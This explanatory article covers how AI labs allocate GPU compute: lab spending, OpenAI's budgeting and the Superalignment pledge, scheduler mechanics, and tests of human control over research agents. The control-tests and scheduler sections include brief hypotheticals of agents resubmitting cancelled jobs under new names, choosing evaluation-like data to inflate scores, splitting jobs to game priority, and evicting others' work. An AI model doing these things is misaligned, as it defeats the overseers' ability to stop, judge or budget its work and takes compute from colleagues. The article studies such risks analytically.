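# AI research agents and the allocation of computing power inside AI labs

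## Experiments, clusters and the meaning of control

Compute allocation is how an organisation divides limited processing power among the people and programs that need it. In an AI lab, a company or institute that builds large AI models, this power comes mostly from GPUs and similar chips, which carry out many calculations in parallel. Labs rarely have enough of them. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told prospective investors in 2026 that customer demand exceeded its available compute. Anthropic's researchers use the same supply. Running one experiment therefore delays another, and a person or program has to choose between them. Research agents, AI models that work in a loop with tools, now write, submit and cancel a growing share of the requests for compute, which raises the question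 of whether people still control what runs.

### From a small test to a large run

An ordinary experiment might begin with a researcher who suspects that a language model would learn faster if it saw more computer code early in its training. This would change the training recipe, which consists of the data, their order and the settings that govern learning. A training run feeds data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers step by step so that its predictions improve. The researcher tests her idea on six small models instead of a full-size one, training three with the usual recipe and three with the new one. She uses three for each recipe because training starts from random numbers, so a single pair could differ by luck.

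The researcher submits each of the six runs as a job to the lab's cluster, a set of networked computers with AI processors that many users share. A job is a request to run a program with stated resources, in this case eight GPUs for 24 hours. The scheduler, the software that picks which waiting job starts next and on which machines, holds each job until eight GPUs are free. When the models have finished training, the researcher submits further jobs for the evaluation, which puts the same questions to all six and scores the answers. The training runs and the evaluation together make up one experiment.

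Labs usually count compute in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour. Six jobs that each run on eight GPUs for 24 hours use 1,152 GPU-hours. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, cites a typical cloud price of about $2 an hour for Nvidia's H100 chip. At that price, the training part of the experiment costs about $2,300.

An advantage in a small model can shrink or vanish in a large one, so the researcher would repeat the comparison at larger sizes before anyone used the new recipe in a model meant for release. Engineers often call these trials "derisking runs" because they reduce the risk of wasting a much larger final training run. Epoch AI estimated that the final training run for GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released in early 2025, used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Even the low ends of both ranges give about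 86 million GPU-hours, enough for 75,000 experiments of the size described above.

A research agent can carry out any of these steps. Given the hypothesis, it can write the training code, launch the six jobs, read the scores and start the next round. The agent is itself a large model, so it needs processors to run, in addition to the processors its jobs use.

### How much compute goes to experiments

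A single test costs little, but a lab runs a great many of them. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, or running finished models for users. The totals came from press reports of documents OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, so they relied on projections for the last quarter. Epoch AI also had to assume a two-year accounting period for part of the research spending.

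Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that about $500 million of the $5 billion, or 9.6 percent, went to the final training runs of OpenAI's released models. The other $4.5 billion or so went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Epoch AI reached that figure by subtraction, so it gives no separate amount for experiments. The figure also measures spending, not computation. Experiments tend to use their chips less efficiently than a final run does, because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs, so their share of the computation is probably smaller than their share of the spending.

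The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai were similar to OpenAI. They had to disclose their research compute when they listed their shares in January 2026, and Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took 22.6 percent of it at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a guess about one family of video models. Without that family, the estimate falls to 12.2 percent.

The OpenAI estimate is now out of date. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes OpenAI's compute in 2025 as split roughly evenly between research and inference, a lower research share than the year before. Anthropic has moved the other way. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving customers took at most 44 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The only figures for the whole of 2025 come from press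 reports, and Epoch AI calls its own reading of them somewhat speculative.

| Company and period | Research and development compute | Serving users | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | Epoch AI, from press reports of investor documents |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about $4.1 billion | about $2.7 billion | Epoch AI, from press reports |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93 billion | $2.38 billion | Tom's Hardware, from the company's filing |
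| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | Epoch AI, from listing documents |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | Epoch AI, from listing documents |

Anthropic's research figure for 2026 includes the cost of running Claude inside the company, so it combines the agents' own compute use with that of the experiments. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These figures don't show which experiments received the compute. Anthropic describes its compute as one shared resource and does not disclose how it divides it between training, research and customers.

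### Three decisions

Three easily confused decisions come between a lab's research budget and a running experiment: how much compute a team gets, which experiment is worth running, and which job runs next. In the example, the lab's leaders had given the researcher's team a number of GPUs for the quarter. The researcher had judged the idea about early code more promising than her other ideas. The scheduler started her jobs at two in the morning because GPUs became free and its rules on priority and past use put her next. The leaders did not need to know about the idea, and the scheduler's rules did not assess whether it was good.

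*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters. It makes a similar distinction between research scientists, who decide which ideas to prioritise and allocate compute, and research engineers, who write the code for experiments and monitor runs for crashes. At the time of the workshop, AI systems appeared to help most with the engineering.

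Submitting a job is often just engineering too. If a researcher asks an agent to try a thousand combinations of settings, the agent submits a thousand jobs, but a person has chosen the experiment. If an agent reads a disappointing score and launches a new run with different data, it has chosen the next experiment itself, though a small one. Counting who submits the jobs therefore doesn't show who decides what the lab investigates. Knowing that people set every team's budget doesn't show this either, because agents could choose all the experiments within it.

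### Four tests of control

"Control" needs a definition that evidence from a lab could confirm or refute. Substantive control, in the sense that matters for experiments, has four tests:

- People set the aims. Someone has chosen the question an experiment is meant to answer, or at least the goal it serves.
- People know what is running. Those responsible can find out which experiments occupy the cluster, and why, soon enough to act on it.
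- People can refuse or stop it. They have both the authority and the technical means.
- People change the outcome when they do. If an agent resubmits a cancelled job under another name, the cancellation has changed nothing. A reviewer who has never refused anything provides no evidence on this point either way.

These are this reference's working tests, not a legal or scientific standard. The best-known philosophical account of control over autonomous systems came out of a debate about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments and campaigners broadly agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but had no detailed theory of what the phrase required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) builds one from an account of moral responsibility by the philosophers John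 Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In their account, a person controls an action when the process that produces it responds to reasons and is the person's own. The paper turns these two requirements into conditions on a whole system of people and machines, called tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the relevant facts, so that it would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies based on whether there was snow in the background, so it misclassified huskies in snow. An agent could fail in the same way in the training example by choosing training data that resemble the evaluation questions, which would raise the score without improving the recipe.

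*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes this kind of gap using the distinction between proximal and distal reasons, from later work by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio. Proximal reasons are close to an action, such as the intention to start this job now, while distal reasons are the wider aims behind it. A system can follow the proximal reasons perfectly and still fail to serve the distal ones.

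Tracing requires at least one person in the chain of design and operation who understands what the system can do and can bear moral responsibility for it. That person need not be acting when something goes wrong. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but responsibility for the crash traces back to the decision to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, quoted in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025), say that no system, however intelligent, is under meaningful control without some person's understanding and endorsement.

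Together, the tests about aims and outcomes come close to tracking. Tracking is stricter in that the system must respond to morally relevant changes, not only to the goals people have given it. It is also looser, because the reasons the system must respond to may belong to designers or legislators, so it can satisfy the condition without always following its operator.

Knowing what is running overlaps with tracing, though a lab could have one without the other. Suppose a research director understands the agents well and accepts responsibility for them, but nobody can say which experiments are on the cluster tonight. The lab would fail the test of knowledge but may well satisfy tracing, because, as *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) points out, the 2018 account requires only some of the people involved to meet its conditions.

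The power to refuse or stop a job has no direct counterpart in the account. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* says people can have meaningful control without operating the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also warn against overvaluing a human presence "in the loop", because a person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has very little control. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that involving a person guarantees nothing when the system works at a speed and scale far beyond human capabilities. These are good reasons not to treat a stop button as proof of control, but weaker reasons to leave it out, since a running experiment uses GPU-hours that other work is waiting for, and holding someone responsible afterwards does not recover them.

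The four tests are easier to check than tracking and tracing, but they lose some moral depth. *Meaningful human control* (2021) observed that tracking and tracing still lacked a general description of the system properties needed to put them into practice. A lab's records can show who proposed an experiment, who cancelled it and whether it came back under another name. They are much less likely to show whether a system responds to moral reasons. Neither approach guarantees good results, because people can be fully in control of a cluster and still use it for foolish or harmful experiments.

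The answers also depend on the level at which people exercise control. A director who sets the aims for a quarter, sees a list of projects and can halt any of them controls projects, but may know nothing about individual jobs. That hardly matters for six small training runs, but it matters a good deal if some jobs inside an approved project serve a purpose that nobody approved. The people best placed to notice such jobs may also have less information as agents do more of the work. Toner and colleagues expected heavily automated research to produce fewer outputs that people can readily understand, and to leave people less time to review each output.

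## How lab leaders divide compute among teams

The researcher in the training example could submit her six jobs because her team already had GPUs for the quarter. How a team gets its share is best documented at OpenAI. The evidence comes mainly from interviews with one executive and from current and former staff, most of whom spoke to reporters anonymously.

### From the whole company to one team

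Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, said in a 2025 interview that executives split the company's compute between research and products, and that the chief scientist and the head of research then divide the research part. He said a small team moves GPUs from projects that are winding down to new ones. Brockman has called allocating GPUs at OpenAI "pain and suffering", a remark that Fortune (2026) repeated in an article on the chip shortage.

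The executives have to compare uses of compute that share no common measure. A GPU serving ChatGPT users supports a business today, while the same GPU in a research project may contribute to the next model or produce nothing useful. The chief scientist and the head of research face a similar problem when they compare untested ideas. The people in these posts may have changed since Brockman's account. The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner* describes several senior leaders leaving in quick succession, after which power seemed to gather around Brockman.

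OpenAI reassesses its compute budget every quarter, as Kahn (2024) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, but a team's needs can change within that time. If a small-model test of early code succeeds in the fifth week, the researcher will want to repeat it at larger sizes straight away, and her team's budget may have no room for that. OpenAI's researchers can then request "flex" compute, GPU capacity beyond their budget, which senior managers can approve or refuse. A team that often wins these requests may therefore end up with more compute than one with a larger quarterly budget.

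### The Superalignment pledge

Kahn's article concerns OpenAI's Superalignment team, which clashed with the company's leaders over its budget and its flex requests. In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI gave the team the task of finding ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, then head of alignment, led the team and aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years.

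Their plan needed a great deal of compute. They wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and run it at very large scale. They also intended to train misaligned models to test whether their methods could detect the worst kinds of misalignment. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike wrote on Twitter that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

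One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never gave the team a clear method for calculating the 20 percent, and listed several schedules that might satisfy it. The differences are large. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could supply 100 million GPU-hours a year:

| Schedule | Each of the first three years | Fourth year | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
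| 20 percent every year | 20 million GPU-hours | 20 million | 80 million |
| 5 percent every year | 5 million | 5 million | 20 million |
| 1 or 2 percent at first, the rest at the end | 1 or 2 million | 14 to 17 million | 20 million |

Under the last schedule, the team could have received very little compute for three years without being able to show that OpenAI had broken its promise.

About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a far smaller amount through the regular quarterly budget, and OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for flex compute. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper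 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. OpenAI soon rehired Altman, and Sutskever left the board and never returned to work. Five sources said the team's access to compute got worse after this. Sources also said Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its share. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. Both accounts may be partly true. If the shortage began when Sutskever lost influence, the team's compute had depended on his standing in the company. If it existed from the start, OpenAI had probably never built the pledge into its budget.

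Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned those who remained. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". His statement supports the anonymous sources' claim of a shortage but gives no figure. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent of compute, according to the short summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

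OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. That summer, in a letter that Senator Schatz's office published, five US senators asked the company whether it would honour the 20 percent commitment and, if not, what the actual percentage would be. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years. Kwon wrote that OpenAI had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company, not one team. Altman made the same point in a post on X, which NDTV reproduced. Neither man said how much compute safety work had received so far.

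The 2023 announcement supports part of this defence. OpenAI assigned the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, called the new team its chief basic research bet, and said it expected many teams to contribute. A small share for the Superalignment team would fit that wording if other teams were using the rest on the same problem, but Kwon and Altman did not show that they were.

"Safety" is also a much wider category than the one in the announcement, where OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to its existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer. Counting those efforts towards the 20 percent makes the promise easier to keep. The category can be widened further. In Stratechery's September 2026 *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that much of the compute behind OpenAI's newest model, Astra, went into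 safety and alignment. He gave no number, and it isn't obvious how to separate compute that makes a model safer from compute that makes it more useful.

The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still deliver most of the compute. Doing so would take a smaller share of its supply than it once would have, because 20 percent of the compute secured by July 2023 is a fixed amount. If OpenAI's supply had since grown fivefold, that amount would now be 4 percent of the total. Readers who took the pledge to mean 20 percent of OpenAI's supply as it grew expected much more.

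A four-year total was little use to a team whose budget came up for review every three months. For the pledge to work, someone had to turn it into a number of GPUs per quarter, and OpenAI's leaders had to keep to that number when other teams wanted the same chips. No AI agent took part in the dispute. People with the authority to refuse the team compute did so, which changed what it could study. By the tests of control set out earlier, OpenAI's leaders had a good deal of control over the outcome, while outsiders who relied on the public promise had almost none.

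### Research and products in competition

OpenAI's growth since then has not ended the shortage. In Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (April 2026), Brockman said that OpenAI had been short of compute for many years and that every team had people whose productivity depended directly on how much they got. He said the company's most intense internal conversations were about how to allocate it. He expected the rest of the economy to have to decide, as OpenAI does, which problems most deserve the output of very large data centres.

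Demand for products could make the competition for compute worse. In June 2026, Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win* reported Brockman's estimate that perhaps 10 to 20 million people were using AI agents, compared with about a billion ChatGPT users. If even a modest share of that billion started using agents, serving them would take many more chips, and executives would find it harder to divide compute between research and products.

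Brockman has an interest in stressing scarcity, because OpenAI has to justify its enormous spending on data centres to investors. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* made this criticism of a video in which he said that demand for products such as image generation was making it hard to invest in research. Stronger evidence of scarcity is that OpenAI had shut down video generation by the time of the interview in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI admired the technology behind Sora, its video product, but could not give it priority when compute was so short and the field was moving so fast. Machine Heart's *What Is OpenAI Racing to Achieve Under Compute Constraints?*, a summary of another interview, lists the remaining priorities as a personal assistant and an AI agent for work.

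Research projects lose compute to other research as well. In *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, Criddle (2026) cited ten current and former employees who said that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the large language models behind ChatGPT. Epoch AI counts training such models as research and development in its estimates. A lab's research spending could therefore hold steady or rise while the compute its researchers have for long-term ideas shrinks.

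A single large training run can have a similar effect. Brockman told Stratechery that Astra was the first model OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 GPUs. In one hour, a run of that size uses as many GPU-hours as about 87 experiments like the test of early code. Executives make only a few decisions this large, but each one affects how much compute is left for everyone else.

### Other companies

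Even Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, runs short of them. Fortune reported the shortage after interviewing Bryan Catanzaro, who oversees Nvidia research teams working on graphics, speech recognition and simulation. Each GPU that Nvidia keeps for its researchers is one it could have sold for more than $30,000.

Anthropic keeps its division of compute private, so it is unclear who decides when two of its research teams want the same GPUs. OpenAI's process is a poor guide to how Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI make these decisions. Google and Meta, for instance, also need processors for their large businesses outside AI research, so executives with no role in research may have more say over research compute than they would at OpenAI.

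### What a budget leaves open

Suppose a team receives 800 GPUs for a 13-week quarter. That comes to about 1.75 million GPU-hours, enough for some 1,500 experiments the size of the early-code test. The leaders who approved the budget know the amount and its broad purpose, such as finding better training data. Choosing every experiment themselves would take nearly all their time, so they leave those choices to the team, which works within quotas that the scheduling software enforces.

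Research agents can draw on the same budget. If agents chose 1,400 of the experiments and people chose 100, the team's total at the end of the quarter could look the same as if people had chosen them all. The leaders might notice only when the results disappointed them, or when the team used up its GPU-hours early and asked for flex compute. Refusing would limit the agents just as refusals limited the Superalignment team, but the leaders wouldn't necessarily know which experiments they had prevented.

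The accounts of OpenAI's process describe compute budgets for teams of people. None mentions an agent with its own budget, though the accounts are too incomplete to rule that out. A researcher who lets an agent use 500 GPU-hours on one question has delegated a task, and she can take back whatever the agent hasn't used. But an agent that could divide a standing allocation among questions it chose itself would be doing part of the job that OpenAI gives to its chief scientist and head of research.

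## How a scheduler decides which job runs next

Executives divide compute in round numbers, such as 800 GPUs for one team for a quarter. The scheduler applies those allocations to individual jobs at any hour, following rules that administrators set in advance. Most published descriptions cover two open-source programs, Slurm and Kubernetes. Slurm is common at universities and research institutes, and SchedMD, the company that maintains it, documents Slurm's rules in detail. Kubernetes began as a tool for running online services across many machines, and OpenAI, among others, has adapted it for training models.

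### Request and admission

For one of the six training runs in the test of early code, the researcher's script requests eight GPUs, some ordinary processor cores and memory, and a time limit of 30 hours, and specifies the account to charge. She expects the run to take 24 hours, so the limit leaves a margin. In *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, a study of Harvard University's research cluster, Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026) explain why accurate requests matter to other users too. Requesting too much leaves the scheduler fewer ways to fit jobs together, while requesting too little causes the job to crash or time out.

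The scheduler checks the request against the team's quota, which limits how much compute the team may hold at once or use over a period. If the team may hold 800 GPUs and its running jobs occupy 796, a new job that needs more than four GPUs has to wait, even if hundreds are idle elsewhere in the cluster. A limit on total use over a quarter would let the team run 1,600 GPUs in the weeks before a deadline, but the team would then have no compute left for the end of the quarter.

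### Ranking the queue

A job that passes admission joins the others that are waiting. Slurm gives each one a priority number, and a higher number puts the job nearer the front. SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin* gives the rule as a weighted sum. Without its less common terms, it is:

priority = (W₁ × age) + (W₂ × fair share) + (W₃ × size) + (W₄ × queue) + (W₅ × service class)

Each factor lies between 0 and 1, and administrators choose the weights W₁ to W₅. Age rises as the job waits and reaches its maximum after seven days by default. Fair share compares the team's recent use with its allotted share. Size can favour large or small jobs. The queue factor depends on which group of machines (a partition in Slurm) the job requests. The service class is a label, such as "urgent" or "standard", with its own priority. Users can lower the priority of their own jobs, but only privileged users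 can raise it.

A site sets the weights to fit its policy. SchedMD gives the example of a site that puts 70 percent of the weight on fair share, 15 percent each on age and size, and nothing on queue or service class. A lab in a hurry to finish one model might instead let the service class outweigh everything else.

Slurm first checks jobs that can displace others, then jobs with an advance reservation, then jobs in higher-tier queues. It compares priority numbers only among jobs that are equal in those respects. An administrator can therefore put one project ahead of all the others without changing the priority weights.

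### Fair share

A fair-share rule lowers a team's priority as its recent use rises above its allotted share. SchedMD's *Classic Fairshare Algorithm* gives the formula that Slurm used by default until 2019:

F = 2^(−U/S)

Here U is the team's fraction of the cluster's recent use, and S is the fraction administrators have allotted to it. A team's factor is 1 if it has used nothing, 0.5 if it has used exactly its share, and 0.25 if it has used twice its share.

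Suppose two teams have half the cluster each, and that team A has accounted for 75 percent of recent use and team B for 25 percent. Team A's factor is 2^(−0.75/0.5), or about 0.35. Team B's is 2^(−0.25/0.5), or about 0.71. The effect on the queue then depends on the weights. SchedMD's sample configuration gives fair share a weight of 10,000 and age a weight of 1,000, with age reaching its maximum after 14 days. Under those settings, two jobs of the same size in the same queue would compare as follows:

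| Part of the priority number | Team A's job, after 14 days of waiting | Team B's job, just submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Fair share | 10,000 × 0.3536 = 3,536 | 10,000 × 0.7071 = 7,071 |
| Age | 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 | 1,000 × 0 = 0 |
| Total | 4,536 | 7,071 |

Team B's job runs first, although team A's has waited two weeks. If administrators changed one line of a settings file to raise the weight on age to 10,000, team A's job would reach the same priority as a new job from team B after about five days. Such a change can affect when a team's job runs more than a good argument for its experiment does.

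Slurm gives older use less weight, with a default half-life of seven days, so a GPU-hour from a week ago counts half as much as one from today. Suppose the teams swap places the following week, with team B using 75 percent of the cluster and team A 25 percent. If we count in whole weeks for simplicity and halve the earlier week's use, team A now has about 42 percent of recent use and team B 58 percent. Their factors become 0.56 and 0.45, so team A again has the higher one.

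Fair share never cuts a team off. A team above its share still runs jobs when the machines would otherwise be idle, so team A may have reached 75 percent because team B had little to run. This makes fair share a much softer limit than a quarterly budget. Administrators who want a hard limit can switch off the half-life and reset the count every month or quarter, but SchedMD advises against this because the cluster could sit idle once teams had used up their allowance.

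The result also depends on what Slurm counts as use. By default, it counts CPU cores multiplied by seconds. Memory, GPUs and other resources count only if administrators assign them weights. SchedMD gives the example of a job that requests one core and all the memory of a 16-core machine. Slurm counts only the one core, although no other job can use the machine. Similarly, on an AI cluster without a weight for GPUs, Slurm would undercount the use of a job with eight GPUs and few cores.

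Since release 19.05, Slurm has used a newer method, Fair Tree, by default. As SchedMD's *Fair Tree Fairshare Algorithm* describes, it first divides each team's share by its use, which gives 0.67 for team A and 2 for team B. It then sorts the teams, sorts the members within each team by the same calculation, and ranks everyone in a single list. If each team has two members with different levels of use, team B's members get factors of 1 and 0.75, and team A's get 0.5 and 0.25.

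The classic formula and Fair Tree can rank the same users differently. Suppose team A has used 55 percent of the cluster and team B 45 percent, and one member of each team accounts for all of its use. Under the classic formula, the idle member of team A gets 0.47 and the busy member of team B gets 0.29, so the idle member goes first. Fair Tree puts everyone in team B ahead of everyone in team A. Under Fair Tree, a researcher whose agent runs jobs on her account all weekend can push her colleagues' jobs behind another team's on Monday morning.

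### Large jobs and backfilling

Once a job is near the front of the queue, the scheduler has to find machines for it. This is fairly easy for a job that needs eight GPUs, which often sit in a single server. It is much harder for a large training run, because the GPUs work in step. Each one processes part of the data, and all of them combine their results before the next step begins, so if one GPU is missing, the others have to wait.

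Giving a large job its GPUs a few at a time can block the cluster. Suppose 96 GPUs are free and two jobs need 64 each. If the scheduler gave 48 to each, both jobs would hold their GPUs indefinitely without starting. It should instead start one job with all 64 and make the other wait. Engineers usually call this all-or-nothing rule gang scheduling, though Slurm's documentation uses the term for letting jobs take turns on the same processors.

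Collecting enough GPUs for a large job takes time, and those that become free early would sit idle. Schedulers reduce this waste by backfilling, or starting a lower-priority job on the idle GPUs if it will finish before the large job needs them. *Job Scheduling*, a guide from the US government supercomputing centre NERSC, gives the example of a job that is next in line and needs ten machines, when five are free now and five more will be free in an hour. The scheduler can start one job that needs a single machine for 15 minutes and another that needs four machines for 59 minutes without delaying the large job.

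According to SchedMD's *Scheduling Configuration Guide*, a backfilled job must not delay the expected start of any higher-priority job. Slurm calculates those expected starts from the time limits of the jobs already running, so a job's stated limit can matter more than its actual length. If a 512-GPU job is due to start in 26 hours on machines that are free now, the scheduler will pass over the researcher's run because she asked for 30 hours, even though the run would finish in time.

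Estimates of how long a job will run are often poor. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites production records in which up to half of all jobs ended early, many because they failed or their owners cancelled them. The scheduler can rebuild its plan whenever a job ends early, but by then another job that would have fitted the gap may have waited for hours.

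Backfilling takes a lot of calculation, so administrators limit it. Slurm considers 100 waiting jobs per round by default. NERSC considers the first 100 for each combination of user, account and service class, and lets only two of each user's waiting jobs gain priority with age. These limits reduce the load on the scheduler and stop users from gaining an advantage by filling the queue with thousands of jobs, which is easier with an agent than by hand.

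A cluster might reasonably run short jobs first, because researchers want quick answers from trial runs. Zheng and colleagues point out that an agent could exploit this rule by splitting a long run into five-minute jobs, saving its progress each time, and getting priority again and again. They present this as a hypothetical problem, not one they observed.

### Preemption and accounting

When an urgent job can't wait for processors to become free, a scheduler can stop a lower-priority job to make room, which is called preemption. Slurm leaves this off by default. According to SchedMD's *Preemption*, administrators who turn it on choose which queues or service classes can displace jobs in others. They also choose whether Slurm cancels the displaced job, returns it to the queue, or pauses it and resumes it later. In one of SchedMD's examples, five small jobs fill a five-machine cluster when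 a job that needs three machines arrives in a higher-tier queue. Slurm pauses three of the small jobs and resumes them when the urgent job ends.

Stopping a training run loses the work done since its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its progress. If the researcher's eight-GPU run has been going for 20 hours and last saved at hour 18, cancelling it wastes 16 GPU-hours, or 160 if it never saved. Administrators can guarantee each job a minimum running time, or allow a grace period (zero by default) in which it can save its work.

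Under a fair-share rule, the computing power a job uses stays on the team's record after the job ends and lowers the priority of the team's next job. The record shows which account ran a job, but not whether a person or an agent was using the account. At Harvard, agents and people used the same accounts, so Zheng and colleagues had to infer which activity came from agents by tracing the programs that had launched it.

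### Quotas and borrowing in Kubernetes

Kubernetes divides work into pods, small groups of programs that run together on one machine. A large training job may consist of hundreds of pods. An administrator creates named priority classes, each with a number, and users assign their pods to these classes. As Kubernetes' *Pod Priority and Preemption* explains, pods with higher numbers go ahead in the queue and by default can evict pods with lower ones. An administrator can also create a class whose pods go ahead in the queue but never evict others. The documentation suggests this for data science, where users may want a job to start soon without destroying work in progress.

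Kubernetes' documentation warns that a malicious user could give their pods the highest priority and so evict everyone else's. Administrators can prevent this by limiting who may use each priority class. An AI agent could cause the same problem without malicious intent if it had permission to use a high-priority class and could reach its goal sooner by doing so.

Kueue, an add-on for Kubernetes, holds jobs back until their team has quota for them. Teams can borrow one another's idle quota if an administrator puts them in the same group. In the example from Kueue's *Cluster Queue*, team A has a quota of 9 processors and team B has 12. When team B has nothing running, team A can use all 21. An administrator can also cap the borrowing. In Kueue's *Administer Cluster Quotas*, team A can borrow at most 6 processors, for a total of 15.

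When team B wants its processors back, Kueue by default starts team B's waiting jobs before any new ones from team A, but team B has to wait for team A's running jobs to finish. Administrators can instead let team B reclaim its quota at once by preempting the borrower's jobs, either all of them or only those with lower priority. Kueue's *Preemption* lists the order in which jobs are stopped: those of borrowing teams first, then those with the lowest priority, then those that started most recently. Borrowed GPUs therefore suit short experiments and runs that save their progress often.

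Teams normally borrow idle quota first come, first served, which favors a team that always has jobs ready. An agent that keeps a long list of experiments waiting could take most of the idle capacity every night without breaking any rule. Kueue's optional fair-sharing mode limits this by splitting idle quota equally, or by weights that administrators choose, and by preempting jobs to restore the balance.

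By default, Kueue lets newer jobs go ahead if an older one doesn't fit, so a job that needs 512 GPUs may wait a long time while small ones keep taking the free space. A stricter setting makes newer jobs wait behind the older one, but leaves GPUs idle. Gang scheduling has mostly come from add-ons, but Google Cloud describes a version built into Kubernetes as a key part of its new scheduler. In Kubernetes 1.37, the feature for treating a group of pods as one unit is still in beta and off by default.

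### Published designs at Google, OpenAI and Meta

Google's Borg runs the company's services and its batch work on the same machines. *Google Borg* (2017), a set of notes on Google's account of the system, lists four priority bands: monitoring, production, batch and best effort (which covers testing). A job in a higher band can displace one in a lower band. Production jobs can't displace one another, because each displaced job might then displace another.

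Borg keeps quota separate from priority. It accepts a job only if the user has quota at that job's priority level. Production quota can't exceed the capacity of existing machines, but Google deliberately granted more quota at lower levels than its machines could supply, so Borg could accept a low-priority job and still leave it waiting. Google allocated quota outside Borg, as part of planning how many machines to buy.

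OpenAI's *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes* (2021) describes a cluster of 7,500 machines that served both large models such as GPT-3 and quick, small-scale research. According to a summary by 01Cloud (2024), a program called team-resource-manager marked certain machines for particular teams, which also helped teams share capacity without much coordination. OpenAI filled idle machines with low-priority placeholder pods to keep the software that adjusts the cluster's size from switching the machines off. According to another summary, by BestHub, OpenAI used a gang-scheduling add-on for training jobs that ran across several machines.

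The post dates from January 2021, before research agents were in use, so OpenAI's current scheduler may work quite differently. Marking machines for a team is less flexible than fair share. It guarantees the team access to those machines, but they may sit idle when the team has nothing to run, unless the software lets other teams use them.

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, a 2024 paper by Meta engineers, focuses on failures in hardware, system software and training programs on two of the company's research clusters. It describes the scale of such clusters as orders of magnitude above anything previously demonstrated. At that size, a scheduler must also deal with failures. Wang and colleagues cite 419 failures during the training of Meta's Llama 3.1, about one every three hours. Because the GPUs in a large run work in step, one broken machine can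 stop thousands of working ones. The scheduler must then replace the machine or put the job back in the queue, and jobs behind it may wait longer.

A more recent account from Google Cloud describes a benchmark in which Kueue managed training, batch and inference work competing for the same cluster. It shows that quotas of this kind can handle a mix of work like an AI lab's. But it doesn't show what quotas and weights any lab uses, and those settings determine which teams wait.

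### Scheduling rules from AI systems

AI systems have also begun to help write the rules. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, produces many versions of a program, tests them automatically and builds on the best. Google used it to improve one of Borg's placement rules, which scores each available machine by how well its free processor cores and memory match a job's needs. A poor match can leave a machine with spare cores but no memory, so no further job fits. Google reported that the new rule recovered an average of 0.7 percent of its computing resources worldwide.

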